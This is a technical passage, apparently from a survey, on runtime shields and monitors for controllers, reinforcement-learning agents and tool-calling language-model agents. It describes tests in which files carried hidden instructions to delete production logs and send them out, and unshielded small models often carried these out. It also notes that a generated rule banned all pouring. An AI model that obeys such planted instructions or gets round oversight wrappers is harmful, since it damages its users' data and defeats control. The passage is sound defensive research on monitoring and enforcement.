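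A limit of order k involves k + 1 positions in a row. The shield needs to store only the last k of them, including the current one, because the action under consideration determines the next one. Cano and colleagues prove that some rules require all k. In their proof, the environment reveals a bit, the system passes through k − 1 identical cells, and the controller must then reproduce the bit. A controller that stores only the last k − 1 positions has no record of the bit by then.

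The number of possible histories grows exponentially with k. To reduce the work, Cano and colleagues solve the limits from lowest order to highest. If a car is already moving too fast to avoid a wall, the algorithm never computes which accelerations would be acceptable from there. On a grid of 540 by 120 cells with limits up to order 4, this method took 24 seconds, while solving everything at once exceeded the one-minute timeout. The method saves little time if the lower-order limits rule out few states, and in one such test it was slightly slower than solving everything at once.

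The resulting shield is maximally permissive, but only for the grid. Its guarantee also holds for a real vehicle if the disturbances in the game cover all the errors from rounding the vehicle's position and timing.

### How long may a monitor wait between checks?

A system that is in a safe set at every check may still leave it briefly between checks. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, shows that if the state can change by at most L per second and the monitor checks it every Δt seconds, the state can move at most L · Δt between checks. So the system stays safe until the next check if its current state is at least that far from every unsafe state.

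In Malik's example, a car must stay at least 3 m behind another, and the gap can shrink by up to 8.5 m/s. The monitor checks the gap every 0.3 seconds. The gap can shrink by 2.55 m between checks, so a check should pass only if the gap is at least 5.55 m. A message to the other car takes another 0.1 seconds, which raises the threshold to 6.4 m.

The same bound determines how long the car can rely on old information. A 20 m gap would take at least two seconds to shrink to 3 m, so the next message must leave within 1.9 seconds. Malik proves that no safe schedule can wait longer under the assumed worst case. More frequent checks allow a smaller margin but need more computation and communication.

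The theory assumes that each response immediately restores a safe margin. But braking takes time, and the gap continues to shrink until the speeds match, so engineers must increase the threshold by the distance lost during braking.

### A fallback controller for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 has the same structure as Simplex, with a human pilot as the main controller. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, typically because of disorientation, distraction or loss of consciousness. DefenceTalk cites 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

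The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, says the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts an automatic recovery "at the last instant". Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude.

Starting the recovery late also helps avoid nuisance interventions. A pilot who flies low on purpose will normally pull up before the last possible moment, so the system does not need to act. If it intervenes wrongly, the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes. But a late recovery leaves little room for errors in the map or the measured position.

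Air Combat Command, which oversees US fighter units, reports that tests up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these recoveries were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. The fourth was unconscious (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). Lockheed Martin later counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog.

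These are counts of individual rescues, not a comparison of crash rates with and without the system. Each rescue is still strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has no other way to recover. The counts leave out unnecessary recoveries, so they don't show how often the system interferes with a pilot who was in control.

Auto GCAS is spreading to other aircraft. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types. Older F-16s are harder to equip because an enforcer needs a way to take over the flight controls, and theirs are analogue. Verger reported in *Popular Science* that installation on more than 300 of them was due to begin in early 2022. In January 2026, the chief of staff of Taiwan's air force said that the US fleet was still not fully equipped (Chin, 2026,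 *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*). Taiwan had 139 upgraded F-16s without the system.

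## How are wrappers used around learned controllers and AI agents?

Auto GCAS protects an aircraft from its pilot, a controller that engineers cannot verify in advance. Controllers that learn by reinforcement pose the same problem. According to a 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, nobody can prove such a controller safe beforehand, because its behaviour is still unknown and often partly random. Many of these controllers, usually called agents, also build no model of their environment, so during training they find out that an action is dangerous by trying it. Engineers can add a penalty for collisions, but the agent must collide before the penalty has any effect, and even a fully trained agent may still choose an unsafe action.

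A shield helps with both problems because its guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues first combined shields with reinforcement learning in 2018, three years after the first paper on shields. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method that relied on a theorem prover. The early applications were computer games, and work on robots and cars came later. Researchers on one early project wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games.

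### Masking actions and overwriting them

In reinforcement learning, a pre-shield becomes an action mask, a list that marks each action true or false. The agent chooses only among the actions marked true. Two widely used learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a mask. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* derives a model from a simulated grid world, computes the shield and supplies the mask at every training step, so the user doesn't have to write the model.

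If the learning algorithm can't take a mask, engineers can use a post-shield. But overwriting actions can slow exploration and assign rewards to the wrong actions. Suppose a drone chooses to fly north, which would take it into a wall. The shield sends it east instead, which brings it closer to its target and earns a reward. If the algorithm records this reward for north, the drone learns to fly toward the wall, which is safe only while the shield is there to redirect it.

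Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, in this case east. The agent then learns nothing about north, because it never experiences the crash. Engineers can compensate by subtracting a small reward whenever the agent proposes a risky action, or by storing such situations and replaying them to the agent. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one, or with the agent's second choice if the algorithm ranks its actions.

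A learning algorithm that converges in Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, provided that the shield's restrictions and corrections stay fixed, because the agent is then learning in another Markov decision process formed by the environment and the shield. The best policy in that process may get less reward than the best policy without a shield. If a shield loosens or tightens during training, this guarantee doesn't apply while the shield is changing.

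As the drone example showed, a shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent away from dangerous areas, but a strict one can also rule out good routes. The speed-up matters most when rewards are rare. The reward function can also be simpler, since it no longer has to teach the agent the safety rules. However, Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise to new situations.

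### Two drones on a grid

Könighofer and colleagues tested a pre-shield on a drone that had to deliver packages on a grid with buildings and a second drone. For the shield, they modelled the second drone as an adversary that tries to collide with the first. The learning drone received a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for each step. They trained it with and without the shield and averaged the results over five runs.

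The shielded drone never violated the safety rules, even during training. An unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took much longer.

The shield made such a large difference because it handled the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone. It also contained a correct model of how both drones could move, which gave the shielded drone an advantage over the unshielded one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that shields speed up learning when the main difficulty is something the shield doesn't handle.

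A good reward also doesn't show that an agent is safe. In one grid world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

### Explaining why the shield blocked an action

Shields are usually large lookup tables that list the allowed actions for every state but not the reasons for allowing them. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) explain a shield's decisions with small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the current state. A single tree for the whole shield can become too large to read, so they split the explanation into three levels. In their example, a car at position 3 approaches an obstacle at position 7, and the operator asks why the car may not keep its speed.

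1. The first tree sorts states into four categories: safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some are), dangerous (none is, but nothing has gone wrong yet) and unsafe (the violation has happened). The car's state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
2. The second tree gives the acceptable actions. Only braking qualifies, because the distance is less than 5 m.
3. The third tree shows what would follow from the blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 in the next step, and from there it will hit the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

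In the largest highway test, the lookup table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. Splitting it into two levels gave a first-level tree with 57 nodes and second-level trees averaging 45. In the simplest highway test, the single tree had seven nodes, and splitting it saved little.

The trees stay small partly because engineers can supply useful questions, such as how far away the nearest obstacle is. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is by its number of nodes, and they leave a study with real users to future work. The trees explain only the shield's decision, so the operator still doesn't know why the agent wanted to keep its speed.

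### Checking each tool call against rules

An agent built on a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run code, send an email or transfer money. It proposes a call, reads the result and proposes the next call. A wrapper can intercept each call before the tool executes it. Unlike a traffic light controller, the agent waits for each result, so the wrapper can often refuse a call, ask a person or end the task. Enforcement is difficult because some calls are irreversible and the policy is often written only in ordinary language.

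In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for such policies. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule runs before every money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the family. The software hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. When a rule's condition is met, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider.

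Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, none of the programs contained the requested flaw. Without these two categories, the rules flagged 91%. Human inspectors judged about one in six flagged programs harmless and let them run.

For a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented the hazardous tasks in all ten categories, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets, so these results show that the rules block known hazards but provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

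*ToolSafe* (2026) uses a learned guard instead of written rules. The guard reads the user's request, the history and the tool descriptions, then judges whether the proposed call is safe to execute. Both systems check only the next action and don't compute whether an action that looks harmless now will leave the agent without a safe one later.

### Predicting where a run is heading

A household agent might turn on the stove and then go to the front door to collect a parcel. Neither action is dangerous on its own, but together they break the rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, tries to predict such violations. Engineers define a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The system uses recorded runs to estimate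 how often the agent moves from each combination of conditions to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, which the monitor uses to compute the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe.

If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows results for simulated household tasks.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
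|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved far more of the work, but the agent could ignore the warning.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested the method on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the longer warning has little practical value.

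By the definitions used here, ProbGuard is a predictive monitor with a response attached. Its Markov chain describes what the agent usually does, without representing the agent's actions as separate choices. The monitor might therefore estimate an 86% probability of staying safe, but it can't identify which next action would be safe, or whether any would be. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, but they calculate that a formal bound on its error would require at least 530 runs in the household tests.

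*SafeMCP* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a winning region. It also counts a state as unsafe when failure has not yet happened but every available action leads to it. A guard predicts which tool calls are safe, and the agent chooses among them, as with a pre-shield. But a shield computes the allowed set from a model that covers every possible outcome, whereas the guard predicts it.

### Turning a manual into a game

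Companies often have written procedures for tasks such as booking travel. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such procedures into a safety mechanism for agents. In the paper's example, an employee must check the distance before booking anything, must not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is left.

Before deployment, several language-model agents translate the manual into temporal logic and test the translation on example runs. An algorithm then builds a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. In each state, the algorithm marks the tools that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the tools that would bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the details of each call, such as the booking class.

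When the agent proposes a forbidden call, MENTOR blocks it, returns the rule and suggests a call that would help. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, up to a preset number of calls. If engineers have access to the model's internal probabilities, MENTOR can work more like an action mask. As the model writes the name of a tool, MENTOR gives probability zero to any piece of text that could only lead to a forbidden tool and raises the probability of useful ones.

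Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how often all five runs succeeded. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, this rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, it rose only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, which is within the margin of error. MENTOR also did better than AgentSpec, though the same translation process produced the rules for both. With the systems that MENTOR outperformed, agents often kept repeating a blocked call because they weren't told what to do instead.

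Unlike the systems described so far, MENTOR computes whether an acceptable continuation remains. But the game covers only the choice of tools, so the solver may still reject the details of a call that the game allows. The guarantee also applies only to the translated rules, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a successful test does not prove that the translation captures the whole manual. During operation, another language model turns the task description and some tool results into formal facts, and it can make mistakes too.

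### Bounding the risk of a whole task

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to a full shield. Its method describes the agent's state with a few true-or-false facts and treats each type of tool call as an action. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and is always available. Engineers list the possible outcomes of every call, and the method estimates their probabilities from logs of earlier runs. Because the logs are limited, it keeps a set C(s, a) of probability distributions that fit the data for action a in state s.

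Let Vₖ(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within k steps from s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after HALT. For other states, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₖ(s) = max over allowed actions a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σₛ′ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The probabilistic shields described earlier assumed that the controller would take the safest action at every later step. This calculation assumes that it takes the most dangerous action the shield allows, so the bound covers the whole task. In the earlier chain of four risky steps, a shield that always allowed action B would have a bound of about 0.34, even if the probabilities were known exactly. To keep the bound within a limit of 0.1, a shield would have to forbid B in three of the four states.

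The algorithm starts by allowing every action, then forbids them one at a time until the bound meets the limit. It prioritizes forbidding actions that the task rarely needs, but it doesn't always find the least restrictive shield. The bound holds for every controller that takes only allowed actions, with a chosen level of confidence in the data. Engineers can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools and the environment stay the same.

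Baheri and Wei tested the shield in a small simulated file system, where harm meant, for example, deleting files and then sending a message. Probabilities were estimated from the logs of a careful agent that had never caused such harm. A shield that used these estimates without correction therefore calculated zero risk, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The new shield assumed that any action with too little data could lead to its worst listed outcome. It prevented the harm while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

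They then attached the shield to small open-weight language models. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model to try again, ending the task after blocking four calls in a row. The table shows results for three of the models, with 150 runs each.

| Model | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
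|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle model succeeded more often with the shield because the shield blocked it from changing file permissions before asking for confirmation, and the model then went back and asked. The smallest model kept starting with a forbidden call and never completed the task. Across all seven controllers tested, none of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm.

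### What a full shield would still need

A full shield for a tool-calling agent needs a model of everything a call might do and a formal definition of harm. The table compares the systems on these two points and on whether they ensure that a safe next action remains.

| System | Model of what happens next | Definition of harm | Does a safe action remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | None | Written rules | Not checked |
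| ToolSafe | None | Judgement of a learned guard | Not checked |
| ProbGuard | The agent's usual behaviour | Formal list of unsafe states | Not checked |
| SafeMCP | A guard's predictions | Catastrophic failure states | Predicted, without proof |
| MENTOR | Game over tools and their results | Manual translated into logic | Yes for the choice of tools, not for their details |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | Possible outcomes, with probabilities from logs | Formal list of unsafe states | Yes, if stopping is safe |

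Baheri and Wei's file system has only six types of call and four facts to track, so engineers can list every outcome. A tool that runs arbitrary code is much harder to model, because one program can read, delete and send files in a single call. If the model treats all programs as the same action, harm is always possible and a strict shield has to block the tool. Distinguishing between programs requires a reliable way to recognise dangerous ones. AgentSpec's rules check the code for suspicious features, but they flagged only 3 of 25 programs in one category of security flaw.

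*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) makes part of the model explicit by using contracts that separate engineers' assumptions about the environment from what the agent must guarantee. The contracts show which assumptions a rule depends on, but engineers still have to find out whether those assumptions are true.

Harm is also hard to define because a rule can ban safe actions or miss dangerous ones. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to turn the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into an AgentSpec rule, it banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Another generated rule, about objects that should not be heated, missed a kettle full of wine. A shield would enforce either rule as written, so it would not correct these mistakes.

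As with the robot carrying a mug, stopping is not always safe. It is safe in the file system because nothing further happens after the agent hands over to a person. But if a household agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on and then stops, the stove stays on. A shield for that agent would have to intervene while the agent can still turn off the stove, and the shield's model would have to include how long turning it off takes.

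## What does a wrapper cost in computation, memory and delay?

A shield uses computing time and memory. A computer solves the safety game once before deployment, and the shield then checks an output at every step. A monitor for the same rules also has to read every input and output, so some of the work at each step would be needed even without enforcement.

### Why post-shields are harder to compute than monitors

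If engineers already have a safety automaton for their rules, they can use it as the monitor without further calculation. A pre-shield also needs the winning region, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game. The pre-shield in the 2017 version of *Shield Synthesis* has the same states as the automaton. If the rules depend on how the surroundings move, the game must also include a model of the surroundings, which a monitor doesn't need.

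A k-stabilizing post-shield is much more expensive because it tracks guesses about what the controller meant. Let |R| be the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules that the controller might break, and |V| the number for the rules it already satisfies. A set of guesses is a subset of the |R| states, so there can be 2^|R| of them. Bloem and colleagues show that the complete game has at most

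((k + 1) · 2^|R| + 1) · 2|V| · 2 · |R||V|

states. The factors count the states of the violation monitor, the validity monitor, the deviation monitor and the automaton for all the rules. A game with x states has at most x² edges, so the calculation takes

O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²)

time. Each new rule can multiply |R|, because the combined automaton keeps track of all the rules at once. For example, adding a two-state rule can raise |R| from 10 to 20, which raises the factor 2^(2|R|) from about a million to about a trillion. If the engineers can prove that the controller satisfies the new rule, it only doubles |V|, and the bound grows by a factor of 16.

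These are worst cases. For the three traffic light rules, the formula allows for 16 sets of guesses, but only six occur. The finished shield has three distinct states, which correspond to H, B and F, so it needs no more memory than the monitor. The prototype's circuit used 41 logic gates and five latches, each storing one bit, although two latches would be enough for three states.

### Bus arbiters and deadlines

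Bloem and colleagues measured how synthesis time grows with the rules for a bus arbiter. The table gives times on a 2.6 GHz processor. The numbers in the first column identify rules in the arbiter's specification.

| Rules enforced | States | Input and output signals | Time with fail-safe mode | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.1 s | 0.26 s |
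| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 s | 12 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 8 | 65 s | 117 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 7 | 242 s | 325 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 10 | 45 s (admissible) | 66 s (admissible) |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 9 | 98 s (admissible) | 129 s (admissible) |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 9 | 432 s (admissible) | 786 s (admissible) |

The number of signals matters as well as the number of states, because each extra signal doubles the combinations in the game. The last three sets are the ones that exceeded the one-hour limit in 2015, but they have no k-stabilizing shield, so those time-outs don't show that the rules were too large.

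Deadlines can make a shield grow much faster than a monitor. The next table covers two common patterns, for shields with a fail-safe mode.

| Requirement | Deadline (steps) | States in automaton | Latches | Gates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If q occurs, p follows | 4 | 7 | 6 | 79 | 0.04 s |
| | 64 | 67 | 14 | 349 | 0.37 s |
| | 256 | 259 | 18 | 890 | 34 s |
| After every q, p comes before r | 12 | 14 | 14 | 2,901 | 5.4 s |
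| | 14 | 16 | 15 | 6,020 | 38 s |
| | 16 | 18 | 18 | 13,140 | 377 s |

For the simpler pattern, a deadline 64 times as long requires about 11 times as many gates. For the pattern with r, two extra steps roughly double the number of gates and multiply the synthesis time by seven to ten. Bloem and colleagues explain that for some properties, the shield must track a large set of possible states after a single error. A monitor does not track these possibilities, and with a deadline of 16 steps, its 18 states fit into five latches.

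The fail-safe mode makes the shield smaller for some patterns and larger for others. Without it, the 12-step shield for the pattern with r grows from 2,901 gates to 49,840, but the 256-step shield for the simpler pattern shrinks from 890 gates to 150.

Later tools handle far more states when the shield doesn't have to infer the controller's intended behavior. Heck and colleagues computed the safety values for a drone model with 87,000 states in under a second. Their shields evaluate each action using the state of the environment, which avoids the exponential step. This result doesn't show that the same tools could build a k-stabilizing shield of that size.

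### The cost per step

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* reports the average time per tick on a 1 GHz ARM processor, with and without an enforcer. The table shows both times for five of the programs tested. The added time is the difference between the two.

| Program | Lines of code | Without enforcer | With enforcer | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
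| Example with A, B and one output | 28 | 1.00 µs | 1.37 µs | 0.37 µs | 37% |
| Faulty heart model | 43 | 1.35 µs | 1.87 µs | 0.52 µs | 39% |
| Traffic light | 171 | 4.04 µs | 4.71 µs | 0.67 µs | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 271 | 7.30 µs | 8.32 µs | 1.02 µs | 14% |
| Pacemaker with faulty heart model | 314 | 9.20 µs | 10.31 µs | 1.11 µs | 12% |

The percentage falls because the programs' own running time grows faster than the added time. The 2016 paper instead attributes the fall to the constant time taken by an extra function call, measured at about 0.1 µs. But the added time triples between the first and last rows, so most of it isn't constant.

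The baseline program does no checking. A monitor would also have to read the signals and update the automaton, so replacing a monitor with an enforcer should add less overhead than the table shows.

Pinisetty and colleagues found smaller percentages for their pacemaker enforcers on an 800 MHz processor. Enforcing one timing policy increased the running time by 0.67–1.42% with a complex heart model and by 6.59–10.14% with a simple one. In both cases, the enforcer added less than a microsecond per tick. But the baseline includes the time spent simulating the heart. A real pacemaker doesn't do this, so the enforcer would take up a larger share of its running time.

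Enforcing policies together can also take longer than enforcing them separately. With the complex heart model, P2 alone added 55 milliseconds over 100,000 ticks and P3 alone added 64. A single enforcer for both added 242 milliseconds, about twice the sum of the two.

### Why the average is not enough

A reactive controller must finish each reaction before the next tick. If it takes too long even once, it may read the next input late or miss it, and deadlines counted in ticks no longer match real time. Engineers must therefore base the tick length on the longest reaction.

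The longest reaction can take much longer than the average one. With the complex heart model and no enforcer, Pinisetty and colleagues measured an average of about 52 µs per tick, so the 583 µs maximum mentioned earlier was about 11 times as long. That maximum is below their 1 ms tick, but random simulation may miss the slowest case. The enforcer's own share of the time is easier to bound if it only looks up stored corrections, because it then does a fixed number of lookups per tick.

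A slow monitor is usually less of a problem than a slow enforcer. A monitor can run alongside the controller and process events from a queue, so a delay makes its report late but doesn't hold up the controller's outputs. An enforcer sits between the controller and the system it controls, so every output has to wait for it.

### A stored table or a calculation at run time

The synchronous enforcer can store one replacement input for each state of the automaton and one replacement output for each combination of state and input. For the traffic light, with three non-error states and two possible inputs, this takes nine entries. Each additional input bit doubles the number of output entries, so 20 bits give more than a million per state.

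The table grows even larger when the surroundings move. Suppose three vehicles drive on a grid of 1,000 cells. A shield computed in advance may have to cover 1,000³, or one billion, combinations of positions. But if each vehicle can reach at most 20 cells before the next decision, at most 20³, or 8,000, combinations matter at that moment.

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the shield starts calculating the risk of every action at the next decision point as soon as the agent leaves the current one, allowing for how other agents might move in the meantime. It then blocks the actions that are too risky. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that these calculations can run in parallel and cover only the decision points that the agent reaches. The shield therefore needs no large database and can work in changing surroundings.

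However, Könighofer and colleagues note that the 2020 method has no upper bound on its calculation time. They consider it suitable when the agent doesn't have to decide at every step and can safely wait for the shield. A traffic light controller can't wait, so its engineers would need a default output for late answers, like the hover command in the earlier drone experiment. They would also have to check in advance that the default is safe wherever the shield might be late.

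Shields with a memory of past decisions fall between these two approaches. Heck and colleagues calculate the safety values in advance, but their online shield also has to store decisions from earlier episodes. The table compares this online shield with a shield that allows no risk. The speeds are averages and include the time spent simulating the environment.

| Model | States | No risk allowed | Online shield |
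|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 decisions/s, 4.5 MB | 1,800 decisions/s, 72 MB |
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 decisions/s, 1.2 MB | 1,600 decisions/s, 362 MB |
| Drone, small map | 1,859 | 2,700 decisions/s, 1.7 MB | 700 decisions/s, 432 MB |
| Drone, large map | 87,000 | 2,200 decisions/s, 10.5 MB | 900 decisions/s, 99 MB |

The online shield is slower because it solves an optimisation problem to check a decision and also updates itself. Its memory use depends mainly on how many decisions it has stored, so the larger drone map needs less memory than the smaller one. Ignoring the history can save a lot of memory. For power management, a shield built from a log took 391 MB with the history and 27 MB without it.

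### Compressing the table

A stored shield for continuous motion often has one entry per grid cell. Four variables with 100 intervals each give 100 million cells, and halving the width of the intervals multiplies that number by 16. Engineers may still want a fine grid, because a shield has to treat a whole cell as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds such shields automatically. It simulates each action from evenly spaced points in every cell to find which cells the system can reach. With four variables and four points per variable, this takes at least 256 simulations for each action in each cell. Engineers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as a running total of costs. Simulation makes the method practical for systems that no algorithm can analyse exactly, but it can miss rare outcomes.

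Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger rectangular regions. It starts with single cells and expands a region only if all the cells in it allow the same actions. The expansion also must not overlap a finished region or cut another one in two. The tool stores the result as a decision tree, in which each test compares one variable with a number. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the original table, and a decision takes at most as many tests as there are on the tree's longest path.

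*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates before calculating the shield so that the grid needs fewer cells. For example, a circular boundary needs many small squares on an ordinary grid, but in polar coordinates it is a single limit on the distance from the centre. In the paper's tests, changing the coordinates greatly reduced the number of cells, and decision trees then shrank the shields by another one to two orders of magnitude. These savings are approximate because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields look similar.

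### Splitting a shield between agents

When several agents act at once, a central shield may have to consider every combination of their states. Ten cars with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ combinations. A shield that covers only one car and the car in front has to consider 100² = 10,000 combinations.

A car can't guarantee on its own that it will avoid every crash, because the car behind may hit it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) solves this for a line of cars by starting from the back. The last car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the car in front. That car's shield can assume this, so it only has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and so on up the line. The shields don't need to communicate during operation. However, engineers have to supply the guarantees, which must not depend on each other in a circle.

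*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that simply dividing a finished central shield among the agents can lose the coordination between them. Suppose each road at the traffic light has its own controller, both roads have red and no ambulance is near. The central shield allows rr, gr and rg. If each controller is told only which colours its own road may show, both may choose green, which produces gg, a combination the central shield forbids.

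One existing method starts with a safe combination, such as rr, and gives each controller more options only if every resulting combination is safe. If it allowed green for the highway, it would have to keep the farm road red. The 2026 method instead searches for a separate obligation for each agent so that together they guarantee the shared rule. At the crossing, a timetable with separate green periods for the two roads would rule out gg if the controllers' clocks agree.

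## What must be true for the guarantee to hold?

The theorem behind a shield is short. If a system starts in its winning region and the environment does only what the model allows, the trace that leaves the shield never violates the specification. Engineers want more than that. They want real cars not to collide and real tanks not to overflow, and this follows only if several premises about the world also hold:

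- The specification covers the harm that the engineers want to prevent.
- The model includes everything the environment can do that affects safety.
- The shield observes the state correctly and in time.
- Every output passes through the shield.
- Nobody can alter the shield.
- The shield works as designed, so it should be small enough to check.

The controller must also keep working sensibly when the shield overrides its output. Otherwise the rules still hold, but the system may stop performing its task.

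### The specification covers the harm

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) describes an enforcer that worked correctly while a tank overflowed. The paper simulates a simplified water treatment plant with three tanks. Each tank is managed by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, and each PLC has an enforcer that checks what it sends. The first PLC runs the pumps that fill tank 1 and the valve that releases water to tank 2. Its enforcer's rule required both pumps to stay off for a set time once tank 1 was full.

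In one test, malware in the first PLC stopped it from closing the valve, and tank 2 overflowed. The PLC never broke the rule, which covered the pumps but not the valve. Lanotte and colleagues then added a second rule requiring the valve to close in the same cycle as the second PLC's request to close it. When they repeated the attack, the enforcer closed the valve itself and the tank did not overflow.

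A proof cannot reveal such a gap, because it takes the specification as given. Simulating faults and attacks can reveal one, but only if somebody thinks of the right ones to simulate.

### The model leaves out nothing relevant

Adding an impossible event to a model is less harmful than leaving out a possible one. An impossible event makes the shield stricter than necessary or prevents one from being built. A missing event can cause the shield to allow an output that leads to a violation.

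*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes how accurate the model must be for two kinds of guarantee. If a shield only has to avoid bad states, its guarantee holds as long as the model contains every transition of the real system. The model may contain extra transitions, and its probabilities may be wrong. If the shield also has to keep a goal within reach, the model must contain exactly the real system's transitions, because an extra one could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

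Engineers can deliberately make a model pessimistic. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) overestimated how fast cars accelerate and underestimated how hard they brake for tests in a driving simulator. The drawback is that the shield brakes earlier than it needs to.

Pessimistic assumptions don't help with a factor that the model omits. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as temperature for a delivery drone, because this makes the model much smaller. But if cold weather weakens the drone's battery, temperature does affect safety, and the shield may allow a manoeuvre that the drone no longer has the power to complete.

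### Outside the winning region

If the model is wrong, the system can reach a state that the shield should have made unreachable. There may be no safe output in that state, but the shield still has to output something. It can fall back on a fixed action or the least risky action, as described earlier for probabilistic shields.

The shield can also fall back on the order in which the backward calculation removes states, because it removes the most dangerous ones first. If an output leads back into the winning region, the shield can choose it. Otherwise, it can choose the output whose next state the calculation removed last.

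Leaving the winning region ends the guarantee but does not make a violation certain. In the traffic light example with a three-step deadline, state B₂ is losing if ambulances can arrive at any time. But if none arrives in the next step, rg is legal and the car gets its green light in time.

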